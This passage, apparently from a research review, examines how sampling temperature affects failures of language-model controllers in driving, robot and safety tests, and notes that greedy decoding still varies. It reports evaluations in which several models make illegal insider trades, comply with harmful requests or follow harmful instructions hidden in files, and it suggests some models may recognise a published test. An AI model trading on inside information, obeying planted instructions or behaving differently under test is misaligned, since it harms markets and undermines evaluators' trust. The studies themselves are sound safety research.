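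Ballestero and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a simpler game. They asked two copies of a model to name, for example, any city in the world, and promised a reward if the answers differed. Across 16 models at ordinary temperatures, the copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. In the ten models the researchers could test at both extremes, matching answers were more common at the lowest temperature and rarer at the highest. Even at the highest temperature, the copies matched more often than pairs of people did.

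Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 16 models, matched 12% of the time when they should have differed. That is a fairly good result, but a question about cities has thousands of possible answers, while a merging car has only two options.

Sampling at the default temperature is often not enough to break a tie. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers puzzle from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When all the agents were copies of the same model and acted at the same time, they got stuck in 25% to 90% of episodes, depending on which of five models was used. Agents that chose at random got stuck in 13.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, but telling it to vary its timing by sometimes waiting a turn or two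 before picking up a fork reduced the rate from 90% to zero.

Telling a model to randomise can evidently vary its choices more than token sampling does, though models don't randomise well in every task. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two studies in which language models favoured some moves in rock-paper-scissors, when the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

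Real cars can have the same problem. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots, and attribute this to the cars' identical strategies. They also warn that adding random disturbances to break a deadlock doesn't guarantee a solution and may violate safety constraints.

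For the merging task, the symmetry argument implies that lowering the temperature towards 0 should make collisions or standstills more common when the cars start level and equally fast. Nobody seems to have tested this. This starting condition is one of 11, so it could add at most 9.1 percentage points to the overall collision rate. At T = 1, o3 had no collisions in this condition, so its copies had enough randomness to avoid them. One o3 trial didn't finish, which would happen if the two cars kept yielding to each other, but Mohammad and colleagues don't say what happened.

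In the other ten conditions, cooling could well have the opposite effect. Suppose the car with the advantage chooses to go first with 95% probability at T = 1, and the other car chooses to yield with the same probability. The cars make conflicting choices 9.5% of the time at T = 1, 0.6% at T = 0.5 and 22% at T = 1.5. The random draws that break a tie between equal cars can also disrupt an order that both cars would otherwise follow.

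## What have temperature sweeps of language-model controllers found?

Because temperature can raise or lower the collision rate, researchers need a temperature sweep to learn its effect on a particular controller. A sweep repeats one experiment at several temperatures and holds everything else fixed. Three sweeps with simulated vehicles and robots gave different results. *LLM-ASSIST* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect on a car's collisions. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) found a small effect on the speeds of 22 cars on a ring road. Hong and colleagues, whose robot agent samples several actions and picks one, found that moderately high temperatures worked best and very high ones worst.

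| | Car in city traffic | Cars on a ring road | Robot filling a cupboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-3 | GLM-4-Flash | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
| Temperatures | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.25 |
| Runs per temperature | 1,114 scenarios | 3 | not given with the results |
| Outcome | scenarios without an at-fault collision | spread of the cars' speeds | objects placed in the cupboard |
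| Lowest value | 97.96% (T = 1.0) | 1.97 m/s (T = 0.1) | 47.0% (T = 2.0) |
| Highest value | 98.05% (T = 1.2) | 2.18 m/s (T = 0.9) | 60.0% (T = 1.25) |

Only the first of the three sweeps counts collisions, and none has confidence intervals. In all three, other software catches some of the model's bad replies before they affect the machine's movement. So none of them measures how often a model crashes at different temperatures when it drives unaided, as the models in the merging study did.

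### A planner that rarely needs the model

Sharan and colleagues used nuPlan, a benchmark for automated driving built from recordings in American and Asian cities. In their sweep, the surrounding traffic reacts to the simulated car. A conventional program called PDM-Closed does most of the driving. At each step it generates 15 possible paths by combining five speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the best-scoring one.

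The language model comes in only when even the best path scores poorly. It then receives a description of the scene and suggests new settings for the planner, such as a larger minimum gap or a lower speed. The planner turns those settings into a path. (Sharan and colleagues attribute the temperature sweep in their text to another version, in which the model writes the path itself. But they label the table with this version, and the figures at T = 1.0 match its results elsewhere in the paper.)

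The car caused a collision in about 22 or 23 of the 1,114 scenarios at every temperature tested.

The planner without any language model also collides in about 23 scenarios, so the model prevents one or two collisions at most. Removing the model makes so little difference that changing its temperature can hardly make more. Other design choices had slightly larger effects, though still only two or three scenarios each. Letting the model trigger the emergency brake raised the collision-free share from 97.81% to 97.96%, and allowing it four suggestions per step instead of one raised it to 98.18%.

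The paper's temperature sweep leaves out a controller that might have responded more to temperature. In a smaller test, GPT-3 wrote the path itself at every step, without a planner, and collided in about a quarter of the scenarios. That rate is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the merging task, and it would leave plenty of room for a change in temperature to raise or lower it.

Some other measures changed more than collisions did. The share of scenarios with a comfortable ride rose from 92.29% at T = 0.2 to 94.90% at T = 1.6, a difference of about 29 scenarios. The share in which the car always kept a safe time to collision (the time until it would hit something if everyone held their course) fell from 94.28% at T = 0.2 to 93.63% at T = 2.0, a difference of about seven scenarios. Higher temperatures may therefore cause slightly more near misses, but a difference that small could easily be chance,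 and the share doesn't fall steadily at the temperatures in between.

The highest overall score, which combines safety, comfort and progress, was 92.24 at T = 1.4. Sharan and colleagues take this as a sign that giving the model more freedom may improve its planning. The evidence for that is weak, because one of the seven settings would score highest even if temperature had no effect, and the scores were close. The lowest was 91.91, and T = 1.2 came within 0.03 points of the best.

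### Twenty-two copies on a ring road

Qi and Guan recreated a 2008 experiment in which Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230 m circular track at about 30 km/h while keeping a safe distance. Stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road. In their simulation, a copy of Zhipu AI's language model GLM-4-Flash controls each of the 22 cars. Every half second, each copy receives its car's speed, the gap to the car in front, how fast that gap is closing and a five-second history, then replies with a speed change of up to 2 m/s in either direction. The cars start about 6 m apart, and each run lasts 300 seconds.

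At the default temperature of 0.6, stop-and-go waves formed here too. The cars averaged 5.44 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. When a conventional car-following program drove all 22 cars, they settled at 7.81 m/s.

Qi and Guan ran the simulation three times at each of four temperatures to test whether random sampling causes the waves. The standard deviation of speed was 1.97 m/s at T = 0.1, about 8% higher at T = 0.6 (2.12 m/s) and 11% higher at T = 0.9 (2.18 m/s). Some of the increase could be chance, because one run reached 2.27 m/s, at least 0.09 m/s above the average for its temperature. Qi and Guan conclude that sampling does not cause the waves.

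Qi and Guan apply the 8% figure to the models' decisions in their abstract, but they measured the cars' speeds, which can behave quite differently. A stop-and-go wave can grow only so far, because a car can't go slower than a standstill and the software caps its target speed at 30 km/h. Once the wave reaches full size, its size depends little on the disturbance that started it. The models' decisions could therefore be much more erratic at temperature 0.9 than at 0.1 and still produce similar waves.

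Qi and Guan's records suggest that sampling helps start them. In one run, every car began with the same speed and spacing, and all 22 copies of the model first chose to hold their speed. Half a second later their answers differed, which the researchers attributed to random sampling. But the simulator also adds small random accelerations to every car, and by then the cars' speeds already differed by about 0.05 m/s. The copies were no longer answering the same prompt, so their answers could have diverged even under greedy decoding.

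Ten seconds into another run, at T = 0.6, three cars were each 5.0 to 5.5 m behind the car ahead and closing slowly. Two of the copies chose to slow down by 0.1 m/s, while the third, which had the smallest gap, chose to speed up by 0.5 m/s. Cars in similar situations made opposite choices in 107 of that run's 600 decision rounds. Counting such rounds at T = 0.1 and 0.9 as well would show the effect of temperature on decisions much more directly than the speeds do.

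Temperature might also matter more in traffic that is only just stable. When language models drove five of the 22 cars and the conventional program drove the rest, traffic kept flowing in five of 11 runs and jammed in the other six. A slightly larger disturbance might have caused jams in some of the runs that kept flowing. Qi and Guan ran the temperature sweep only with language models in every car, where jams formed anyway. They expect temperature to have little effect on the tipping point because it had little effect on the size of the waves. But temperature could affect how often waves start without affecting their size, and they acknowledge that testing this would take a separate sweep.

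### Why the ring road cannot measure crash risk

A large effect on decisions still wouldn't appear as crashes in this simulation, because safety software sits between each model and its car. In normal driving, the software converts the requested change of speed into an acceleration and smooths it. If the gap is below 2.5 m and shrinking, a car-following formula can override the model and brake harder. If a collision is less than two seconds away, the software stops smoothing and allows immediate braking at up to 8 m/s². As a last resort, it cuts the car's speed to 0.5 m/s when the gap is under 0.2 m.

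Qi and Guan weakened this protection in two further runs with the same model and prompt.

| Safety software | Collisions in one run | Standard deviation of speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0 | 2.11 m/s |
| Soft | 84 | 1.98 m/s |
| Minimal | 7,848 | 3.00 m/s |

The safety software explains the zero in the first row. With minimal protection, the same fleet collided 7,848 times in five minutes, or 26 times a second, so the program probably counts every moment of contact as a new collision. Going from full to soft protection, in the middle row, produced 84 collisions, yet the speeds became slightly less spread out. A small change in the spread of speeds across temperatures is therefore poor evidence that the risk of a crash changed little.

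Switching off the safety software wouldn't make this a good test of temperature either. With 22 unprotected cars on the road for five minutes, the share of runs with a collision would rise from 0% to nearly 100% at every temperature. A useful sweep would need shorter runs, a count of separate crashes per kilometre or, with the software on, a count of its interventions.

The simulation is also slow. A full run takes 13,200 calls to the model, which Qi and Guan estimate at 10 to 15 hours when three calls run at a time. Three runs at each of four temperatures take about 158,000 calls. In the merging task, two cars make about ten calls in total before reaching the merge point, so the calls for a single ring-road run would be enough for about 1,300 merging trials. The compute per call differs between models, but simulating short encounters between two cars is clearly a more efficient way to collect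 crashes.

### A robot that samples several actions

Hong and colleagues found a much clearer temperature effect. In their test, a simulated robot arm had to put objects of different shapes into the compartments of a cupboard. At T = 0, 52.6% of the objects ended up in a compartment. The rate rose to 60.0% at T = 1.25 and was still 59.8% at 1.5. It then dropped to 49.5% at 1.75 and 47.0% at 2.0.

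A second model picks the best of the agent's candidate actions, and another experiment in the paper varied the number of candidates. The agent placed 53.0% of the objects with one candidate, 60.0% with six, and 58.8% with ten. At T = 0, where the candidates are identical, it placed 52.6%, about the same as with one candidate. Most of the benefit of a higher temperature therefore seems to come from giving the second model different actions to choose from. There is no reason to expect the same benefit for a controller that carries out its first answer, like the ones in the merging study.

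According to Hong and colleagues, so many candidates are incoherent or physically impossible at temperatures above 1.5 that good scoring can't make up for them. The ten-point drop between 1.5 and 1.75 is hard to dismiss as chance, even without confidence intervals, because it is large and the result at 2.0 is lower still. The 0.2-point difference between 1.25 and 1.5 is too small to be meaningful.

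The best temperature for this robot may be a bad choice for a car, because one terrible action may end a driving trial. The robot can try again after a failed placement, which uses one of its 50 steps, and the agent retrains itself on its failures as it works. A temperature that occasionally produces a terrible action could therefore score best on this measure if the other actions were good.

### What happens to an unusable plan

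A sweep's results also depend on how the software handles an unusable plan. In *RoCo*, Mandi, Jain and Song (2023) built a system in which language models, one for each robot arm, discuss a task and agree on a plan. Before the arms move, software checks whether they can reach their targets and whether they would collide. If the plan fails a check, the software tells the models why, and they can try again.

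In a small test of this idea, Mandi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to plan collision-free paths for three agents in a three-dimensional grid with obstacles. With up to five attempts per run, it succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and needed 2.73 attempts on average. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about one third per attempt would produce that result, so retrying can let a planner succeed in most runs even when most of its attempts fail.

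Retrying also changes how a temperature effect would appear in the results. Suppose a higher temperature raised the failure rate of a single attempt from 67% to 75%. The share of runs in which all five attempts fail would rise from about 13% to 24%. These failures would appear as extra attempts and unfinished tasks rather than collisions, because the check comes before the movement.

*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite rule for HIVE, a system that lets a player command up to 2,000 simulated soldiers by chatting with a language model. The model writes one plan for the whole battle, which assigns each group of soldiers a destination and a simple program to follow. A single wrong identification number invalidates the plan, and HIVE never prompts the model for another, so a sampling error unrelated to strategy can lose the entire game.

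If a higher temperature made 30% of plans invalid, a system with HIVE's rule would lose 30% of its runs before they started, while a system that allowed five independent attempts would lose 0.24%. The same model at the same temperature could therefore seem much more reliable in one simulator than in another.

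## How much does temperature move other agent failures?

A higher temperature makes a failure ten times as common in some language models and has no measurable effect in others. The best evidence comes from failures other than collisions, such as trading on inside information or answering a request for harmful instructions. These tests take few resources to run, so researchers can collect hundreds of samples per temperature and see how the failure rate changes with temperature. The sweeps with vehicles and robots were too small or too well protected to show this.

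### Insider trading at eleven temperatures

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested seven models as share traders in a simulated company. Each model is under pressure to make money and has a tip that it can't legally use. The scenario comes from work by Scheurer and colleagues. It follows a fixed script until the model makes its decision, so every trial at a given temperature starts from the same text. Libert and colleagues ran it 300 times per model at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They set top-p to 1.0, which removes no tokens.

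| Model | Trials with an illegal trade | Change as T rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% | none |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% | slight fall |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% to about 30% | rises, then levels off from T = 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% to 53.3% | rises until T = 0.6, then falls |

(Libert and colleagues don't describe the curve of the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B.)

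Mistral behaves much like the controllers that make only misjudgements. Its most likely action is the illegal trade, and a little more randomness sometimes leads it to do something else. Qwen behaves much like the controllers that make only slips, since its most likely action is legal and it goes wrong only when sampling picks a less likely one.

The softmax formula roughly matches Qwen's curve. If a single token decided between trading and not trading, a rate of 30% at T = 0.7 would imply 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1. The measured rates were at least 16% at T = 0.3 and about 30% at T = 1. The measured curve is flatter, perhaps because the decision depends on many tokens, but the difference could also be noise, since separate batches of 300 trials at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points.

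DeepSeek's curve is harder to explain. In a choice between two options, the less likely one approaches 50% as the temperature rises and never falls back. A third outcome must therefore have become more common above T = 0.6. The model might have held off trading, made a different trade, or written something the scoring program didn't recognise as a trade. Libert and colleagues don't say which. Variation between batches makes the exact position of the peak uncertain, but it's far too small to explain a rise of 48 points.

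The results for the three models that never traded illegally may be weak evidence about temperature. Libert and colleagues also tested many versions of the scenario with different names, tools and wording, and these models made no illegal trades in 27,000 trials. The models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this published test and refuse. In either case, refusing would be so much more likely than trading that no temperature up to 1 would make a visible difference. GPT-5's result is also doubtful because the model reportedly doesn't accept a temperature setting, and Libert and colleagues don't explain how they set one. Its rate may have stayed flat because all eleven measurements used the same setting.

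Rewriting the scenarios affected the other four models more than temperature did. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, each model's rate of illegal trades varied by 49 to 89 percentage points between versions that kept the same facts and choice. Llama's ranged from 0% to 88.7%. A temperature curve therefore applies only to one model with one prompt. If new wording made the illegal trade the most likely action instead of an unlikely one, the rate of illegal trades could fall with temperature instead of rising.

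### More varied answers need not mean more failures

Several researchers have measured how temperature affects refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipping if its five replies didn't all get the same label.

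| Requests that flipped | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

All four models became less consistent. Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's rose by about half and then stopped rising.

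However, the flip rate can rise without the failure rate rising. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at T = 1.0, where the replies varied most. Suppose that at T = 0 a model always complies with 5 requests out of 100 and always refuses the rest. Its compliance rate is 5%, and no replies flip. If at T = 1 it complies one time in five with 25 of the requests and always refuses the other 75, its compliance rate is still 5%, but replies to 25 requests flip. A driving model could change in the same way, from crashing every time in a few starting conditions to crashing occasionally in many, without any change in its collision rate.

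The inconsistency was also concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Sampling has the most influence when a model gives similar probabilities to different responses, which in the merging task would probably be when neither car has a clear lead.

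In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used temperature as a stress to provoke failures and counted them directly. In a first test of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

The rise didn't reappear in Broadwater's main test, which used 90 different prompts and temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% at T = 0 and stayed about the same at the higher temperatures. Changing the prompts raised its rate at T = 0 by 14 points from the first test, where changing the temperature had moved it by only two. The rates for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were also roughly flat, but the rate for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of one of the models that never traded illegally, fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

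### When incoherent output passes for safety

The five-point fall in GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate at higher temperatures may have come from fewer gibberish replies, and probably doesn't mean the model became safer. Broadwater counted three main kinds of failure: harmful content, failure to refuse a harmful request clearly, and gibberish. At T = 0, 6.1% of the model's replies were gibberish, 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% failed to refuse clearly, so only gibberish was common enough to explain a fall of that size. Greedy decoding can trap a model in repetition, and a higher temperature may have reduced this. Broadwater doesn't give the breakdown at higher temperatures, which would show whether gibberish fell.

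If gibberish didn't count as a failure, the rate at T = 0 would be 1.7% instead of 7.8% and could not fall much further. Excluding gibberish also raises the ratio of Gemma's failure rate to GPT-OSS's from 2.5 to 11, because none of Gemma's replies were gibberish.

Most safety tests, by contrast, score gibberish as harmless, which can make a badly degraded model look safe. The clearest case is in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which tested an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on two standard sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The tests used top-p 0.9 and six temperatures up to 1.6, with two automatic judges for each set.

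| Replies judged harmful | T = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| SORRY-Bench, the benchmark's own judge | 14.7% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| AILuminate, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 as judge | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 7.5% |

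Up to T = 1.0, temperature has little effect on the number of harmful replies counted in SORRY-Bench, whichever judge scores them. Between 1.0 and 1.3, the count more than doubles when Claude is the judge but falls by almost two thirds with the benchmark's own judge.

At T = 1.6, the benchmark's judge finds no reply that fulfils a harmful request. Latif and colleagues attribute the zero to degenerate text rather than greater safety, because the model could no longer write well enough to help with any request. The same problem may already have lowered the figure at T = 1.3.

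Claude's higher counts are also ambiguous, because OLMo may have refused less often or Claude may have mistaken harmful-sounding fragments in half-broken text for real assistance. Llama Guard 2 also reports more harm at high temperatures, so the whole increase is less likely to be one judge's error. The safest conclusion is that OLMo's behaviour changed somewhere above T = 1.0, but these counts don't establish how much more dangerous it became.

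Top-p could cause the sudden change after a long flat stretch, because it lets more unlikely tokens through at high temperatures. Latif and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep without truncation. At T = 1.0, replacing top-p with top-k or min-p made little difference.

Incoherence might also explain the low compliance Larsen found at T = 1.0, as Larsen suggests. The judge had no label for a garbled reply and would probably have labeled it a refusal. Larsen doesn't count the garbled replies, though, so we can't confirm this.

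A driving simulation can hide incoherence in the same way. If a controller's output becomes so poor that its car stops well short of the merge point and stays there, the car won't hit anything. The trial ends in a timeout, so the collision rate falls even though the controller can no longer drive.

### Agents that act over many steps

Tests of agents that use software tools are closer to driving than refusal tests are, because the agent makes a series of decisions with feedback in between instead of giving one reply. Government AI institutes from several countries ran such tests together and reported them in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The report identifies the models by letter instead of by name.

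South Korea's institute tested Model A, a large commercial model, on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Handling a task safely meant, for example, refusing a malicious request or ignoring a harmful instruction hidden in a file. The institute ran the tasks five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. The share of tasks that the agent handled safely didn't change significantly with temperature, whichever of two judge models was used.

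This flat line is more informative than the ones at zero in the insider-trading test, because the rate could have moved far in either direction. In the wider exercise, Model A handled between 33% and 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language. The main weakness is that the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Random mislabelling makes real differences look smaller. If a judge mislabels 20% of safe runs and 20% of unsafe runs, a true change of 10 points appears as 6. The test could have missed a modest effect, but a rise like DeepSeek's should still have been obvious.

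The institutes also gave two open models computer-security puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text by running commands. On one set of 79 puzzles, Model E's average score fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the number of different tool actions it tried rose by 142%. Model F's success rate hardly changed.

Seah and colleagues suggest that truncation protected Model F, which used top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, while Model E used neither limit. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and nobody ran either one with the other's settings.

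These are failures of skill, and an agent that can't break into a computer is arguably safer than one that can. But a driving controller that loses skill becomes more dangerous. Model E may therefore be a better guide to driving than a model that refuses harmful requests, since it had to work through many steps and respond to the result of each one.

### Why average accuracy can stay flat

Some well-known evidence suggests that temperature hardly matters. Renze (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a multiple-choice exam with five styles of prompt. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had no statistically significant effect on their performance. Those models are now old, but several newer ones in La Rosa's 2026 tests also kept their accuracy as the temperature rose.

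This result is consistent with DeepSeek's tenfold rise, because an average score can barely change even when a rare error becomes much more common. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a higher temperature raises its rate of serious blunders from 0.1% to 1%. Even if every additional blunder replaces a correct answer, accuracy falls only to 79.1%. On an exam of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so an examiner would probably not notice the drop.

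The same blunders could cause many crashes in a controller. If a trial involves ten independent replies and any blunder causes a collision, the collision rate rises from 1.0% to 9.6%. A blunder on the exam loses only one point, like any other wrong answer, but in a trial it can cause a collision even if the other nine replies are good.

An exam score can also stay flat when a model makes both slips and misjudgements, because a higher temperature adds some errors and removes others. The total may barely change even if many of the wrong answers are different. In a vehicle, a change in which errors occur could matter a great deal, because hesitating for a second on an empty road does almost no harm, while accelerating into another car may cause a crash.

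### What carries over to driving

Failure rates had no standard relationship with temperature in these tests. As temperature rose, they stayed flat, rose and levelled off, rose and fell, drifted down, or held steady until a sudden change above T = 1. Different models gave different curves on the same task, so a temperature sweep of one driving model is weak evidence about another. Gemma's results suggest that changing the prompts can also change the curve for the same model.

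The sizes of these effects don't carry over to the merging task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which can make refusal far more likely than compliance. Nobody is known to have trained o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to give way in this merging task, and some of its starting conditions are deliberately close to a tie. A collision also depends on distances, speeds and the other car's response, so there may still be time to brake after a bad decision, whereas one bad decision is enough to make an illegal trade.

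The curves still give a sense of how much Gemini 2.5 Pro's collision rate might change with temperature. At T = 1 the rate is 25.45%, similar to Qwen3 235B's illegal-trade rate of about 30% at the same temperature. If Gemini's collision rate changed in the same proportion as Qwen's illegal trades, it would be about 1.4% at T = 0. If it followed Mistral's curve instead, it would be somewhat higher at T = 0 than at T = 1. Neither result is a prediction, and the merging study gives no reason to prefer one curve over the other.

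## Does a temperature of zero remove the randomness and the risk?

A temperature of 0 does not remove the randomness or the risk. A model can still give different replies to the same prompt, because its rounding errors depend on how busy the server is. A repeatable controller can also crash, and if it crashes from one starting position, it will crash from that position every time. Many commercial models no longer accept a temperature of 0.

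### Why greedy decoding can give different replies

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the largest logit, so if the reply changes, the logits must have changed. The change starts because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

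Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a graphics processor that repeats exactly the same calculation makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this by multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times. Every result is identical to the last bit.

To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order. A prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at a busy moment than at a quiet one, and the user can neither see nor control the batch size.

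These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished recipe that reads "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may change too.

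*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* treats this noise as a small temperature that remains when the user sets the temperature to 0. At a background temperature of 0.01, a model that gave "merge" a probability of 50.0% and "yield" 49.9% at T = 1 would still choose "yield" about 45% of the time. If the probabilities were 87% and 12%, it would practically never choose "yield".

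### How much greedy runs vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different replies, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models.

Latif and colleagues ran their OLMo 3 model twice with greedy decoding and the same settings. Only 63% of its replies to SORRY-Bench and 55% of its replies to AILuminate were identical in both runs. The share of harmful replies changed less, from 3.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 5.4% to 4.8% on AILuminate.

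The longer a model reasons, the more chances small differences have to change its reply. When the same team ran four versions of a small reasoning model twice, at most one reply in 100 was identical in both runs. The replies typically matched for the first 400 to 500 characters and then diverged. One retrained version gave more harmful replies than the original in the first run (20 against 14, out of 200) but fewer in the second (11 against 20). Both models in the merging study also reason before they answer, so their replies would probably diverge in the same way.

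The insider-trading test offers even clearer evidence that some randomness remains at T = 0. Because every trial began with the same text, a perfectly repeatable model would have made the illegal trade in all 300 trials at that temperature or in none. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral each made it in only some of them. Libert and colleagues don't identify the cause, but rounding and differences between servers could both contribute.

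Rates in repeated batches varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at T = 0. At higher temperatures, chance alone would produce about this much variation. If the true rate is 30%, for example, six batches of 300 typically span about 7 points. At T = 0, this variation means the models behaved as if sampling were still on.

Different text doesn't always lead to a different decision. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, repeated calls at T = 0 returned different wording, but the verdict stayed the same in all four checks. A driving model's explanation could also vary in wording while its 20 accelerations stayed the same. But in a closed loop, one changed acceleration changes every later prompt.

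More capable models aren't necessarily more consistent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents repeatedly on the same tasks, found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Order matters in a merge, where braking before or after the other car commits can determine whether there is a crash.

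### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Software avoids the batching problem if it adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call this batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Making output repeatable reduces the server's throughput, by roughly a third according to *GYROval*. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a single request that needs repeatable output slows every other request in the same batch, and total throughput falls by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why engineers use deterministic computation mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by keeping the fast software and controlling the shape of the batches instead, which made repeatable output 15% to 324% faster than with batch-invariant software.

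Other things vary besides batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models, both offer a repeatable mode. *Vosti* (2026) tested these modes while changing how the server divided long prompts and whether it reused stored computation for prompts with the same opening, among other things. The logits still changed in both modes. Reuse could easily matter in a driving simulation, because the controller receives much the same instructions every second.

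Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, list two further sources of variation that remain at a temperature of 0. One is expert routing. Many large models consist of sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If a rounding difference changes the router's choice, different experts process the token, and the logits may change by much more than the original rounding error.

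The other is a silent update, when a company changes the model behind an unchanged name. This is a particular problem for a temperature sweep, because if a researcher tests T = 0 one week and T = 1 the next, an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of temperature. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) limited this risk by making all its calls, 200 to each of six models, within about three minutes and checking that each service reported the same model name every time.

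Coqueret and colleagues conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through commercial interfaces. Running an open-weight model locally gives more control, but the result still depends on the combination of hardware and software. They propose a reporting standard for research articles and advise treating each output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement. For models that analyse data, Cui and Alexander (2026) similarly recommend doing several independent runs and examining the spread of results.

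### What a repeatable run shows about risk

Suppose an engineer solves all these problems and gets a controller that always does the same thing in the same situation. The merging task has 11 starting conditions, so there are only 11 different trials to run. Running each one ten times gives 110 trials, as in the original study, but the 99 repeats add no information.

The collision rate could then only be a multiple of one eleventh, such as 0%, 9.1% or 18.2%, so it could never equal the human rate of 2.83%, however well the model imitated people. A result of 0% would mean that the controller's most likely actions avoid a crash from these 11 positions. It wouldn't show whether the controller was very unlikely to choose a worse action or came close to choosing one every second.

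*GYROval* cites a statistical warning by Miller about the same problem. Suppose that each trial depends on one choice, and that the chance of a crash at T = 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across starting positions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At T = 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the variance rises to 1/4. Repeating trials averages out the sampling randomness at T = 1 but doesn't help at T = 0, where an experimenter needs up to three times as many starting positions for the same precision.

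The average can change too. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1, the average crash rate is 2/3 at T = 1 but 3/4 at T = 0. (These are the figures *GYROval* gives from Miller's example, which is about true/false questions.)

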